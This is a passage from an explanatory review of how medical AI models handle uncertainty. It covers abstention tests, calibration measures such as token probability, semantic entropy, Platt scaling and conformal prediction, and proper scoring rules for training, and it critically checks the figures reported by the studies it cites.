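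| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Chose a wrong option with confidence above 80% | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 42.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 42.4% | 87.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 18.6% | 69.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 15.6% | 82.8% | 97.0% |

Each question still had four options, so a model choosing at random would have abstained 25% of the time. Three of the five models abstained less often than that, including GPT-5, which was the most accurate of the five on the original questions.

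GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but gave fewer than half as many confident wrong answers. It rated its confidence above 80% for 23% of its wrong choices, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. Removing the right option lowered GPT-5's average confidence by about 12 points, from 80.9% on the original questions, even though it usually still picked an answer. Someone who saw only the chosen letters would think GPT-4o more cautious, but someone who ignored every answer rated 80% or lower would be misled far less often by GPT-5.

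"Insufficient information" was probably not the right reply, though. The researchers left the text of the questions unchanged, so each one contained as much information as before. If a question asks which enzyme a drug blocks, deleting that enzyme from the answer options doesn't make the question unanswerable. A model that can identify the enzyme has to choose between naming a wrong one and replying, also wrongly, that the question doesn't give enough information. "None of these" would have been a fair option. Some of the supposed hallucinations may therefore come from models that detected the missing answer but had no accurate way to report it.

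The experiment also can't show how often the models would have abstained if the correct option had been listed. A model that always chose "insufficient information" would have scored 100%.

The figures for LLaMA-3 are inconsistent. Tahermazandarani and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of replies that are not abstentions, which should give 84.4%, but they report 79.8%. They also report confident wrong answers on 82.8% of questions, which is more than their total for all wrong answers. Both discrepancies would disappear if about 5% of the replies named no valid option and the researchers counted them as wrong in one table but not the other. The paper does not mention any such replies.

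Models may do badly on these questions because they have learned what right answers to exam questions usually look like. *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions* (Dolan, 2025) describes a JAMA Network Open study suggesting that models rely heavily on recognising familiar answer patterns. A model that works this way would pick the next most familiar answer when the familiar one is gone.

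A newer test scored questions with missing answers separately from unanswerable ones. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) gave two OpenAI models 1,373 questions from MetaMedQA, a medical question set that includes both kinds. "Metacognition" here means a model's ability to judge its own knowledge.

| | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 56.4% | 84.9% |
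| Missing answers recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.5 recognised unanswerable questions more than three times as often as GPT-5 abstained in the answer-removal experiment. The questions and instructions differed, so not all of the gap reflects progress between the two models, but language models evidently need not have low abstention rates. GPT-5.5 still answered more than two fifths of the unanswerable questions, and its average confidence in its wrong answers was high. These recognition rates also do not count answerable questions that a model wrongly treats as unanswerable.

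### Cases with a missing clue

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested whether models become less confident when warned that information may be missing. They used the original 500 questions, with the correct option still included, and added warnings of three strengths. In the mildest, they noted that some clinical details might be incomplete. In the strongest, they told the model that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and that it should answer cautiously if it was uncertain. The table compares the results with no warning and with the strongest warning. Confident errors are wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence, shown as a share of all questions.

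| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | 3.4% → 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 49.8% → 49.2% |

When the models were falsely warned that the questions were missing information, their average confidence fell by one to four points and their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers take the small drop in confidence as evidence that the models fail to respond to uncertainty, but a well-calibrated model should keep its confidence the same when its accuracy stays the same. Most of these models were already overconfident, and the warnings did little to correct that.

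The warnings also had more effect than the averages suggest. Confident errors fell by about a third for GPT-4o-mini and by more than a quarter for GPT-4o, probably because many ratings dropped from just above 80% to just below it. That would be a real improvement for a clinician who relies only on highly rated answers, though the benefit depends on the threshold.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with information removed. It used about 2,000 questions, half from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams, and half from AMBOSS, a private question bank. GPT-4.1-mini listed the key facts in each question, picked the one whose absence would most hinder an answer, and rewrote the question without it. The models being tested then answered the original and shortened questions, with and without an option to abstain.

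Human annotators reviewed a sample of 49 shortened questions and judged that in 38 of them a clinician would defer, ask for more information or order further tests. The model in this comparison, from the open Qwen family, abstained on only five of those 38.

The model also abstained in two of the other 11 cases. Machcha and colleagues conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily, since five of its seven abstentions (71%) were justified. But abstention was appropriate in 78% of all the cases, so a model that abstained at random would have done about as well. The model abstained on 13% of the questions where abstention was appropriate and 18% of those where it was not. Seven abstentions are too few to compare these rates properly, but they provide no evidence that the model could distinguish the two kinds of question.

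The instructions may have discouraged the model from abstaining. They stated that only one option was correct and told the model to "make your best effort and select the correct answer", even when one of the options was to abstain. The model might have abstained more often if the prompt had explained when to do so.

By guessing, the models also stayed almost as accurate without the clue, although the annotators usually rated it as essential. Exam writers choose details that point to the answer, so a model can often infer the intended diagnosis from the details that remain. The details in a real patient's history aren't chosen this way, so a missing clue would probably reduce accuracy more.

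Larger models did not consistently abstain better, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning made much difference. The Qwen models abstained slightly less with their built-in reasoning mode on. Offering the option to abstain raised the models' measured uncertainty more than removing the clue did, which Machcha and colleagues take as a reason to offer the option. But their measure counts how many options a model can't rule out, so part of the increase may come simply from having one more option on the list.

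### Diagnosis as information arrives

Doctors rarely have all the information at the start. They usually begin with a differential diagnosis, a list of diseases that could explain what they know so far, and shorten the list as test results come in. Keeping several diseases on the list lets them hold back from a single diagnosis and still help the patient.

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case went in stages from the differential diagnosis through tests to a final diagnosis and treatment. The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential, where they often failed more than 80% of the questions. The Philadelphia Inquirer drew on this study to report that models were wrong 80% of the time when they had limited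 information.

Calling these replies "wrong" is harsh, because a reply passed only if it included every disease in the answer key and no others. If a question lists eight diseases and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the rest, it would get all eight right only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). In the paper's regression analysis, accuracy on differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points below accuracy on final diagnosis, which is a clear weakness but a smaller one than the 80% failure rate suggests.

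Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on a single disease, whereas clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rate cannot establish this, because a list failed whether it had one disease too many or one too few. Counting the diseases each model named would be more informative. *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from the researchers' own institution, Mass General Brigham, links the poor lists to a lack of information. But the two stages also require different answers, and a full list is harder to get exactly right than a single disease.

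The models ran without optional reasoning settings or web search. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* adds that access to guidelines or calculators, which the study did not test, could change the results.

Another kind of exam, the script concordance test, directly measures how people revise a judgement. The examinee reads a case, a possible diagnosis and one new fact, then rates how the fact changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. For example, the case might be a patient with sudden chest pain, the diagnosis a blood clot in the lung, and the new fact a normal result on a clotting test. *The script concordance test* (Custers, 2018) describes a scale from −2 (the fact almost rules the diagnosis out) through 0 (it changes nothing) to +2 (the diagnosis is now almost certain). Examinees get full credit for the rating chosen by the most members of an expert panel, and less credit for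 ratings chosen by fewer members.

According to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, McCoy and colleagues published a set of 750 such questions for language models in NEJM AI in 2025. The preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 resident physicians (qualified doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

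| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.8% |
| o1-preview | 58.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.4% |

The models matched or beat students on several of the exams but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, did worse than GPT-4o, although it outperforms GPT-4o on most medical exams.

AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes the models' low scores to overconfidence. On this scale, an overconfident model would treat a weak clue as decisive, choosing +2 where most experts choose +1. ICT&health's *Study* reports McCoy's view that models overrate trivial details and fail to change their conclusions when the patient's information changes. It adds that some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful has made them more overconfident.

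A low score may have other causes, because answers are scored by their agreement with a panel, not against known facts. Custers also discusses a concern that examinees can inflate their scores by choosing options strategically instead of using their knowledge. The four models are at least a generation old, so their scores are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would do.

In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026; not the team behind the MASK benchmark) collected confidence ratings at each stage of a consultation, which neither of these exams does. They used 583 cases from three sources: simulated patients, recorded conversations between doctors and patients, and written exam cases without answer options. A model first saw about 1% of the information (a single exchange or sentence), then 20%, 40% and so on up to the full case. At each step it had to name a diagnosis,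 and the researchers compared 27 existing ways of estimating its confidence.

The paper gives an example of the problem in which a patient has stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. An unreliable model diagnoses appendicitis with a confidence of 98. When the patient mentions watery diarrhoea, it switches to a urinary tract infection with a confidence of 95. A reliable model asks more questions first. It reaches a confidence of 90 in gastroenteritis only after learning that the patient's wife and daughter also fell ill after lunch at the same restaurant.

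No existing method was reliable across all three sources. Some ways of asking the model for its confidence worked comparatively well on the simulated patients and the conversations but poorly on the exam cases. The researchers argue that a confidence estimate must reflect both how well the diagnosis fits the information and how complete that information is. For example, three symptoms can fit appendicitis perfectly but be too few to diagnose it.

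Their own method, MedConf, builds the confidence score from evidence:

1. The model proposes a diagnosis from what the patient has said so far.
2. A search tool retrieves medical reference text on that disease, and the model turns it into a list of symptoms with their importance.
3. The model marks which of these symptoms the patient has, which the patient's account contradicts and which nobody has mentioned yet.
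4. A weighted sum of these marks gives the score.

With Llama 3.1 on the simulated patients, MedConf's AUROC was 0.129 higher than the average for the 27 existing methods. The gain over the best of those methods must be smaller, but the researchers report that MedConf also beat the strongest ones with both models and all three sources. Its score is also more useful in practice than a bare percentage, because the unmentioned symptoms suggest what to ask next.

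MedConf checks one disease at a time, so it could score a wrong diagnosis nearly as high as the right one when two illnesses share most of their symptoms. It might also give a correct diagnosis a low score if the patient has an unusual form of the disease. Part of the link between confidence and accuracy may also reflect how much information the model has collected. Accuracy tends to rise as a model learns more about a patient, so even a score that only counted the patient's answers would tend to be higher for correct diagnoses.

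### The cost of withholding answers

Declining to answer avoids some errors but also withholds some correct answers. Model B from the first section got 57 of its 60 high-confidence answers right but only 23 of its 40 low-confidence ones. If it withheld the 40 low-confidence answers, its error rate would fall from 20% to 5%, but the user would lose 23 correct answers to avoid 17 wrong ones.

| What model B does | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
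|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| Withholds the 40 answers with low confidence | 60 | 57 | 3 | 5% |
| Withholds 40 answers at random | 60 | 48 | 12 | 20% |

The last row shows the average result of abstaining at random. The error rate stays the same however often the model abstains, and the model loses 32 correct answers to avoid eight wrong ones. A high abstention rate is therefore useful only if the model abstains on the questions it is more likely to get wrong. The Qwen model's seven abstentions gave no evidence that it could do this.

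Withholding model B's 40 answers is worthwhile if one wrong answer does more harm than about 1.35 correct answers (23 divided by 17) do good. This is another form of the penalty threshold from the discussion of guessing. A wrong answer about the dose of a blood thinner probably does that much harm, but one about which cream to try first for dry skin may not.

Some real models show a much better trade-off than model B between errors avoided and correct answers lost. In the test on blistering diseases of the mouth, withholding Claude Opus 4.7's low-confidence answers would have removed only four correct answers and cut the error rate from 8% to about 1%. Few broader tests are likely to show such a good trade-off.

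An overall error rate also doesn't show which patients go without answers when a model abstains. If model B's 40 doubtful answers mostly concern rare diseases, patients with common illnesses will hardly notice the change, while those with rare ones will get almost no help. Researchers could check for this by reporting abstentions separately for each kind of question, as Boie and colleagues recommend for calibration.

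Holding back has a smaller downside when a model can do something more useful than decline. If it is unsure because it lacks knowledge, it can refer the question to a pharmacist or specialist, who may supply the correct answer after a delay. If the case lacks information, asking the patient one well-chosen question may be enough to reach a sound answer. An exam that only lets the model answer or abstain gives no credit for referring the question or asking for more information.

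## Which measurements of uncertainty work better than asking the model?

A model can hold back answers that are likely to be wrong only if something identifies them. The model's stated confidence does this poorly in most tests. Researchers have tried several alternatives, which differ in the resources they need, the kinds of answers they suit and who can use them.

### The probability of the chosen letter

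When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, it computes a probability for each letter before it writes one. If C has a probability of 0.62 and B has 0.30, the model will usually write C, and the 0.62 can serve as its confidence. This method needs no extra prompt and almost no extra computing, but it works only if the developer releases the probabilities, usually as logarithms called log probabilities.

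*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared token probabilities with stated confidence. The researchers gave nine models available in 2024 about 2,500 US medical licensing questions from MedQA. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence rating from 0 to 100, and the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to that letter. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones in six of the models.

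| Model | AUROC of stated confidence | AUROC of letter probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2-27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Letter probability also had a better Brier score than stated confidence in all nine models, though only narrowly for GPT-4o (0.09 against 0.10). GPT-4o got 89% of the questions right, so a constant confidence of 89% would have scored 0.89 × 0.11 ≈ 0.098. Neither measure did much better than that. GPT-4o's letter probabilities ranked its answers usefully (AUROC 0.87), so their weak Brier score must come from the values of the probabilities.

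The probabilities are too high. The cut-off that best separated GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones rounds to 100%. Above it, 98% of answers were right, compared with 66% below it, so an answer with a probability of 99% could fall in the less reliable group. For stated confidence, the best cut-off was 92%. Above it, 95% of answers were right, compared with 79% below it. Bentegeac and colleagues appear to have chosen these cut-offs using the same questions they used to report the results, which makes both measures look somewhat better than they would on new questions.

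They also describe the lower Brier scores as better calibration, but the Brier score depends on discrimination too. On a separate measure of calibration error, stated confidence sometimes did better than letter probability in the larger models.

Letter probability worked less well for small models in a language they knew poorly. On questions from mainland China's licensing exam, its AUROC was 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8B. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that models that reason at length are also a problem. Such a model has usually argued for an option before it writes the letter, so the letter may have a probability close to 1 even if the argument is wrong.

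### Probabilities in longer answers

In free text, no single token's probability gives the model's confidence in its answer. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers, because an answer of 50 tokens with a probability of 95% each scores 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Averaging avoids this but can hide a low probability on an important token. If a dose has a probability of 30% and the other 49 tokens have 99% each, the average is still about 98%. The same fact can also be worded in many ways. "G12C", "KRAS G12C" and "the G12C form of KRAS" split the probability of one correct answer, so the probability of each wording understates how certain the model is about the target.

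In *Med-CAM*, Halevy, Ghate and colleagues (2025) tried to correct for words that a model would have written even without the patient's details. They ran each question twice, once with the details and once with "N/A" in their place, and compared the token probabilities of the two answers. If a token has a probability of 0.6 with the details and its counterpart has 0.2 without them, the ratio is 3. An average ratio of 1 means that the details made the model no more certain, which is a reason for it to abstain.

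On three of four small open models, this method beat prompts that asked for confidence, with accuracy up to 28 percentage points higher on the questions the models answered. However, the researchers chose the abstention threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a set of practice questions, requiring only that the model answer at least three of them. A model can reach high accuracy under that rule by answering very few questions, so the gain is weak evidence of how useful the method would be in a clinic.

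### Asking the same question many times

Another approach is to ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, the best-known version, groups answers by meaning before comparing them, so different wordings of one answer count as agreement. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, naming G12C six times, G12D three times and another protein once. The three groups contribute 0.306, 0.361 and 0.230 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.90 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Higher entropy means more disagreement among the answers.

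| How ten answers divide into groups | Share of the largest group | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.23 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

The two middle rows have the same majority, but the entropy is higher when the remaining answers are scattered.

The formula doesn't account for whether answers are true, so if the model names G12D all ten times, the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*, point out that this can happen whenever a bias in the prompt or a missing piece of evidence affects every answer. When Testoni and Calixto asked Llama-3.1-70B each question 20 times, its most common answer was wrong on about 17% of questions. On roughly a quarter of those, none of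 the 20 answers was right.

Even so, semantic entropy performed best overall in their comparison of ten open models. It worked well on nearly all of them, including the smallest, a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows results for two models that reason before answering, on questions from common specialties.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1-70B: AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-70B: ECE | s1.1-32B: AUROC | s1.1-32B: ECE |
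|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Features of the reasoning text | 0.793 | 0.014 | 0.769 | 0.039 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

Testoni and Calixto also cite an earlier comparison that tested older models on open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment. Agreement between repeated answers again worked better than both token probability and stated confidence, although its calibration was imperfect.

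Grouping was easy in their own test because the models chose from listed options and software could group the answers by letter. In real free text, a person or a program has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. A language model might treat "5 mg twice a day" and "10 mg a day" as the same answer when the difference matters for that drug, or as different answers when it doesn't.

The "features of the reasoning text" in the table are an alternative that takes less computation because it needs only one answer. Testoni and Calixto counted the words, word-pieces, questions and uses of "Wait" in a model's reasoning, then fitted a formula that predicted from these counts whether the answer was right. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy in both DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1. "Wait" went with lower accuracy in DeepSeek-R1 but slightly higher accuracy in s1.1, so the formula has to be fitted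 separately to each model. Its very low ECE comes partly from this fitting, which used the correct answers to 40% of the questions, whereas semantic entropy was not fitted to any correct answers.

Sampling did much worse in Sharma and colleagues' test, which used published case reports with seven possible diagnoses. Agreement among the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.760 for the probability of the chosen option. The likely reason is that they set the temperature at 0.2, while Testoni and Calixto used 0.6. At a low temperature, a model repeats the same answer even when it is unsure, so there is little disagreement to measure.

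Sharma and colleagues propose a different use of repetition. For each diagnosis on a fixed list, the model writes descriptions of invented patients, and software measures which of them most resemble the real case. The method achieved an AUROC of 0.923. It also produced different diagnoses, which were 96% accurate on average, compared with about 50% when the researchers asked the same models directly. The AUROCs therefore describe different sets of answers, and part of the improvement must come from the software that compares texts. The method also needs a complete list of possible diagnoses in advance, which isn't available for a patient with an unexplained symptom.

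### Combining agreement with stated confidence

Stated confidence and agreement can fail on different questions, so combining them might work better than using either alone. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, using 94 multiple-choice cases from a Korean ultrasound society. Four models received the images with a brief history and answered each case 20 times, stating a confidence each time.

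The combined score is an answer's share of the 20 replies multiplied by the average confidence stated with it. If 12 replies give A with an average confidence of 80%, A scores 0.60 × 80% = 48%. If the other eight give B with an average of 90%, B scores 0.40 × 90% = 36%. The model's answer is then A, with a confidence of 48%.

| Model | AUROC: confidence stated in the first reply | AUROC: share of replies that agree | AUROC: combined score |
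|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 |

Han and colleagues conclude that the combined score is the most reliable indicator. It was the only one that performed significantly better than chance in all four models. But asking once did slightly better for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and with 94 cases, most of the differences are within the margin of error. The combined score was clearly better than asking once only for Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also devised the score after collecting these results, so, as they acknowledge, it needs to be tested on new cases.

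The combined score also improved calibration, cutting GPT-5's ECE from 0.176 for the first stated confidence to 0.098. Some of this improvement is mechanical, because a product of two shares can't be larger than either of them. The score therefore lowers a model's confidence, which helped here because all four models were overconfident. The same formula would probably make calibration worse for an underconfident model, such as Claude Opus 4.7 in the test on blistering diseases of the mouth.

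Repeated errors were a problem for GPT-4o. Its replies to the same case agreed with each other about as much as the other models' replies did, but its majority answer was right in only 47% of cases, so agreement was almost no help in deciding which of its answers to trust.

Asking the same question repeatedly is also slow and expensive. One reply from GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average and used about 6,300 tokens. Twenty replies took 29 minutes and used about 128,000 tokens. Running them at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce the cost. Han and colleagues found that ten replies were about enough, which halves the cost. A hospital might accept the remaining delay and cost for a difficult scan but not for every routine question.

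### Correcting the numbers with checked cases

If a model says 95% whenever it is right 70% of the time, someone who knows this can simply read 95% as 70%. Recalibration does the same systematically. A clinic collects answers from the model, has experts mark them, and fits a curve that converts the original confidence *c* into a corrected one. Platt scaling, a common method, uses the curve

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}}$$

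Suppose the model is right 70% of the time when its stated confidence is 95%, and 50% of the time when its stated confidence is 85%. Setting *a* = 8.47 and *b* = −7.20 converts 95% to 70% and 85% to 50%.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested recalibration on questions about medical images, using eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters. All eight were overconfident, and larger models were no better calibrated. Rewording the request for confidence did not consistently improve calibration, but Platt scaling did. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions, such as those with a yes-or-no answer, and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones.

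Platt scaling did not change the AUROC because it raises or lowers confidence but keeps the answers in the same order, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one still does. In Bentegeac and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52. Recalibration would change nearly all its ratings to roughly its average accuracy, which would not help a doctor choose which answers to check.

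To change the order, the correction needs a second source of information. Byun and colleagues added a score for how poorly an answer is tied to the image. They asked the model ten times about the original image and ten times about a slightly altered version, and calculated the score from the two sets of answers. With *h* for this score, the corrected confidence becomes

$$c'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}$$

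The fitted *b* was never positive, so a worse score never raised confidence. On open questions, the addition raised the AUROC by 7.3 percentage points on average. For InternVL3-8B, a mid-sized open model, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.614 to 0.742. On closed questions, the results were inconsistent, and the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" was more informative.

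Ten to 25 marked answers were enough for most of the benefit, and results levelled off after 100 to 200. A hospital department could mark that many in a few days. But Byun and colleagues fitted and tested their curves on public question sets, and a clinic's own patients may differ. A curve fitted to straightforward scans will leave the model overconfident on difficult ones. A curve fitted to all specialties together will also leave it overconfident in any specialty where it does much worse.

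*Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that does not need marked answers. The method challenges a model's answer about a medical image, then passes the question, the answer and the model's defence to a second language model, which gives a new confidence rating. This reduced the ECE by about 40% on average, but it still ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 across four models. The AUROC stayed between 0.55 and 0.59. The second model was a text-only version of Llama 3, so it rated the answers without seeing the images.

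### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction replaces the confidence figure with a set of possible answers. The user chooses a rate, such as 90%, and the method makes each set large enough to contain the right answer at about that rate. Testoni and Calixto tried a version based on repeated sampling:

1. They took 320 questions with known answers from each of six common specialties and put every question to a model 20 times. Each question's score was the share of replies that did not choose the correct option. If 17 of 20 were correct, the score was 0.15.
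2. They sorted the scores and took as the threshold the value that 90% of them did not exceed.
3. For a new question, they asked the model 20 times and gave every option a score in the same way. The set consisted of all options with scores at or below the threshold.

For Llama-3.1-70B the threshold was 0.65, so an option needed at least 35% of the replies to enter the set. If the replies split 60%, 30% and 10%, the set holds only the first option. DeepSeek-R1-70B had a threshold of 0.75, which lowers the cutoff to 25% and would let in the second option as well. If 20 replies split 6, 5, 5 and 4, no option reaches Llama's 35% cutoff and its set is empty.

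The 90% rate holds if the new question comes from the same pool as the earlier ones. The score of its correct option is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all the scores, so it has only about a 10% chance of landing among the worst 10%, where the set would miss it. The rate holds even if the model is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, although a bad model produces larger sets.

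| Model | Sets containing the right answer | Average number of options in a set | Questions where no reply was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 93.8% | 1.18 | 1.7% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 90.1% | 1.40 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.5% | 1.08 | 4.6% |

Llama-3.1-70B fell short of 90% in every specialty and on every type of question. A shortfall of 4.5 points on about 870 questions is probably too large to be chance, so the new questions seem to have differed from those used to set the threshold. The same could happen in a clinic whose patients differ from the cases used for calibration.

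The last column shows a limit of this version. An option that never appears in the replies gets the worst possible score, so the set can include it only by including every option. For Llama-3.1-70B, any threshold that didn't include every option could have covered at most 95.4% of the questions.

Even an overall rate of exactly 90% is an average over many cases and does not apply to individual patients. Suppose 90% of patients have common illnesses and 10% have rare ones. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 97% of the first group and 27% of the second, the overall rate is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 27% = 90%. The method meets the 90% target, but 73% of patients with rare illnesses get a set without the right diagnosis. A system could also reach 90% by listing every possible diagnosis nine times out of ten and nothing the tenth time, although each set would then be certain either to contain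 the right diagnosis or to miss it.

Testoni and Calixto's results show smaller gaps of this kind. OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra medical training, met the target overall, but in infectious diseases its sets contained the right answer only 86.2% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each specialty would help if each had enough marked cases, but the target would still be met only on average across the patients in that specialty.

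A set of possible answers can be more useful to a doctor than a percentage because it names the alternatives to rule out. This works only when the possible answers can be listed, and there is no obvious equivalent for a paragraph of advice about managing diabetes.

### Training a model to state its true confidence

All the methods so far work around the model's unreliable stated confidence. Developers could instead train the model to state its confidence accurately, by making the reward depend on both the answer and the confidence. The model answers a question and states a probability *q* of being right. Software then checks the answer against a key, calculates the reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward replies more likely.

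The reward formula has to be one that exaggeration can't exploit. Suppose a model's answer has a true probability *p* of being right, and the penalty is the Brier score. The expected reward is

$$-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=-(q-p)^2-p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on *q*, and the squared term is smallest when *q* = *p*, so stating the true probability gives the highest expected reward. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. With *p* = 0.7, a stated confidence of 70% has an expected reward of −0.21, compared with −0.25 for 50% and −0.30 for 100%.

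Training with a penalty equal to the plain distance between *q* and the outcome, without squaring, would teach the model to claim certainty whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. With *p* = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30.

The Brier reward has a loophole of its own if developers use it alone. A model that gives an answer it can tell is wrong, with 0% confidence, gets a perfect reward of zero. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24. Adding one point for a correct answer closes the loophole, because the expected reward for stating the true probability becomes

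$$p-p(1-p)=p^2$$

The honest attempt now scores 0.36 and the deliberate error still scores 0. But the model can also raise *p* by giving a vaguer answer, so the marking has to require a fixed level of detail. Otherwise, the training may produce answers that are well calibrated but of little use.

A harsher proper rule gives a reward of ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence is penalized 0.98 under the Brier rule and about 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. The logarithmic rule seems better suited to medicine, where confident errors do the most harm, but errors in the answer key would also do more damage to training.

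The mathematics shows which statement scores highest, but not how close a trained model will come to making it. To come close, the model needs some internal signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues' work on abstention suggests that models often have this signal but don't use it. Training shapes confidence only on the kinds of questions it includes, so a model that has learned to rate its exam answers may still misjudge its advice to a worried parent.

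Threatening a model with punishment in the prompt does not replace penalizing it during training. Du and colleagues told four models they would be punished for giving a wrong answer with high confidence. Average ECE rose slightly in three of them and fell slightly in the fourth.

### Differences between specialties and kinds of question

Testoni and Calixto found that semantic entropy is much more reliable in some specialties than in others, and that the best model depends on the specialty and on what the user wants from it. They did not rank the methods separately for each specialty, so their results can't show whether a cardiologist should use a different method from a paediatrician.

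In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B was the most accurate model, at about 89%. Llama-3.1-70B was less accurate, at about 85%, but better calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the 3-billion-parameter Llama answered only 51% of questions correctly, yet its semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other model's did. Semantic entropy can be quite good at detecting a small, inaccurate model's errors, partly because so many of them are easy to detect.

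Models did best on questions about definitions and worst on questions about medical procedures, where their uncertainty was also less informative. OpenBioLLM-70B was the most accurate on procedures, at 71.5%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination there, so a surgeon who chose it for its accuracy would get the least reliable warning of its mistakes.

GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, had similar accuracy in cardiology (89%) and gastroenterology (90%), but the AUROC of its semantic entropy was 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the model gave only about 15 wrong answers in each field. In speech and language pathology, where the questions or answer key may be faulty, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

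The calibration figures for GPT-4.1 are harder to believe. For speech and language pathology, the paper reports that the model's ECE and Brier score average 0.016. But the model was right only 31% of the time, and its confidence didn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so its Brier score alone should have been about 0.21.

### What closed models allow

Anyone can download an open model and read its probabilities or train it further. Customers of a closed model often can't use methods that need access to its internal workings, because the developer decides what outsiders can see.

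| Method | What it needs | Extra cost per question | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Log probabilities | Almost none | Only if the developer releases them |
| Features of the reasoning text | The full reasoning and some marked answers | Almost none | Only if the developer shows the full reasoning |
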